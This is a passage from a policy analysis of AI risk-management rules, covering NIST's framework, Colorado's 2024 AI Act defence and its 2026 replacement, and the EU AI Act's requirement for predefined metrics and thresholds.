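| Several metrics | A list of metrics to report together | Organisations' willingness to report the bad ones |
| Expiry dates | A date on every metric it names | A replacement |
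| Outside testers | A condition for claiming to follow the framework | Access to systems, and enough qualified testers |

Expiry dates are the easiest condition to meet, because NIST controls its own documents. Reporting several metrics together would also cost most organisations little. The other three conditions need institutions and budgets that a document can't create. A firm of ten people might drop the framework altogether if outside testing were required, so NIST could reserve that requirement for systems that can do serious harm.

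### Colorado's defence

A voluntary document can gain legal effect when legislators refer to it in a law. Colorado did this in its AI Act of 2024, which covered "high-risk" systems that make or strongly influence decisions about things like jobs and loans. According to LexBlog, the act used NIST's framework to help define a reasonable risk management policy and to help companies establish a defence if the state sued them.

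IRMI, which publishes information on insurance and risk, sets out the terms of that defence. A company had to show two things:

- It had discovered and corrected the violation itself, through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review.
- It otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It could also use another recognised framework that was at least as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general had designated.

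The burden of proof was on the company. Suppose an employer found that its hiring tool rejected qualified women too often, and fixed it. To show that it followed ISO/IEC 42001, the employer could have presented a certificate from an accredited body. NIST offers no such certificate for its framework, and the framework sets no values for metrics. The employer would have had to argue that the metrics it chose under MEASURE 1.1 were suitable, and the attorney general could have argued that they weren't.

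No court had to settle such a case. The AI company xAI challenged the act on constitutional grounds, and the US Department of Justice intervened on its side. The law firm McDermott reports in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* that a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the act on 27 April 2026. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, so the original act will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

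The replacement starts on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's legal challenge delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Companies must instead tell people when automated technology influences an important decision about them (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*, 2026). If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person can ask the company to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. Companies must keep records for at least three years.

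These duties are much easier to enforce than a duty to comply with the framework, because an official can check whether a letter arrived within 30 days. But they don't measure risk. An employer could send every letter on time while its tool wrongly rejected 40% of qualified applicants.

### The EU's duty to define metrics

The European Union's AI Act goes further than either Colorado law by making metrics a legal duty. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a documented risk management system throughout a system's life, as Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*. As part of this, they must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Article 15 also requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions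 for use.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A bank's model for scoring loan applicants would fall under the first date. Its chatbot for questions about fees would probably face only transparency rules, such as having to tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

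The words "prior defined" stop a provider from running ten tests and then choosing the one it passed, provided somebody checks when the metric was set. The provider can still choose an easy metric in advance, because the Act doesn't name any metrics. The Act also doesn't specify what makes a threshold "probabilistic". The bank in the earlier worked example would meet its 1% limit if the limit applied to its estimate, but not if it applied to the top of the confidence interval.

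The Act leaves such details to European standards, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released the first draft, prEN 18286, for public comment in October 2025. It covers quality management systems, so it concerns a provider's procedures and doesn't set an acceptable error rate for credit scoring. Unless another standard does, two lenders could define different metrics and both comply, much as the two banks can under NIST's framework. Under the Act, however, a regulator could demand to see the metrics and challenge them.

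### Whether legal weight favours named metrics

A bad metric does more harm once it has legal consequences. While a framework is voluntary, a bank that realises its metric is misleading can drop it the same day. If a law or a legal defence depends on the metric, the bank has to keep reporting it, and may put more effort into improving the number than into fixing the problem. A single legal metric also gives every developer the same target. If every bank's chatbot had to pass a test with the same 1,000 questions, the companies that sell chatbots would train them on those questions, and every bank that bought from them would have the same undetected weaknesses.

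But vague duties are also unfair once penalties depend on them. A company can't know in advance whether its choice of metric will satisfy an official, and two officials may judge the same evidence differently. Large companies can afford lawyers and long reports to defend their choices. A small firm with a safer system might be penalized because it documented less.

A fixed threshold also produces errors, but people can calculate how likely they are. Suppose a law allows at most 1% harmful answers in a sample of 2,000. A bank with a true rate of 0.8% would fail about 13% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1.2% would pass about 24% of the time. The first bank could reduce its chance of failing to well under 1% by checking 20,000 answers instead, which would take two reviewers a combined 1,330 hours or so. If an official decided what was "acceptable" instead, the bank would have no comparable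 way to protect itself.

Legal consequences seem to strengthen the case for prescribing a procedure more than the case for prescribing a metric. Companies could be required to choose a metric and limit in advance, explain the choice and report every result. That duty is fairly easy to enforce, and it doesn't give the whole industry one number to game. A named metric needs stronger evidence of validity to have legal force than to appear in a list of suggestions, and there needs to be a quick way to remove it if it fails.

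The defence in Colorado's original wording referred to the "latest version" of NIST's framework, so NIST could have removed a failed metric from the defence by revising its own document, without waiting for legislators. It could have added a metric in the same way, which would have let an agency that writes voluntary guidance change the terms of a legal defence without a vote.
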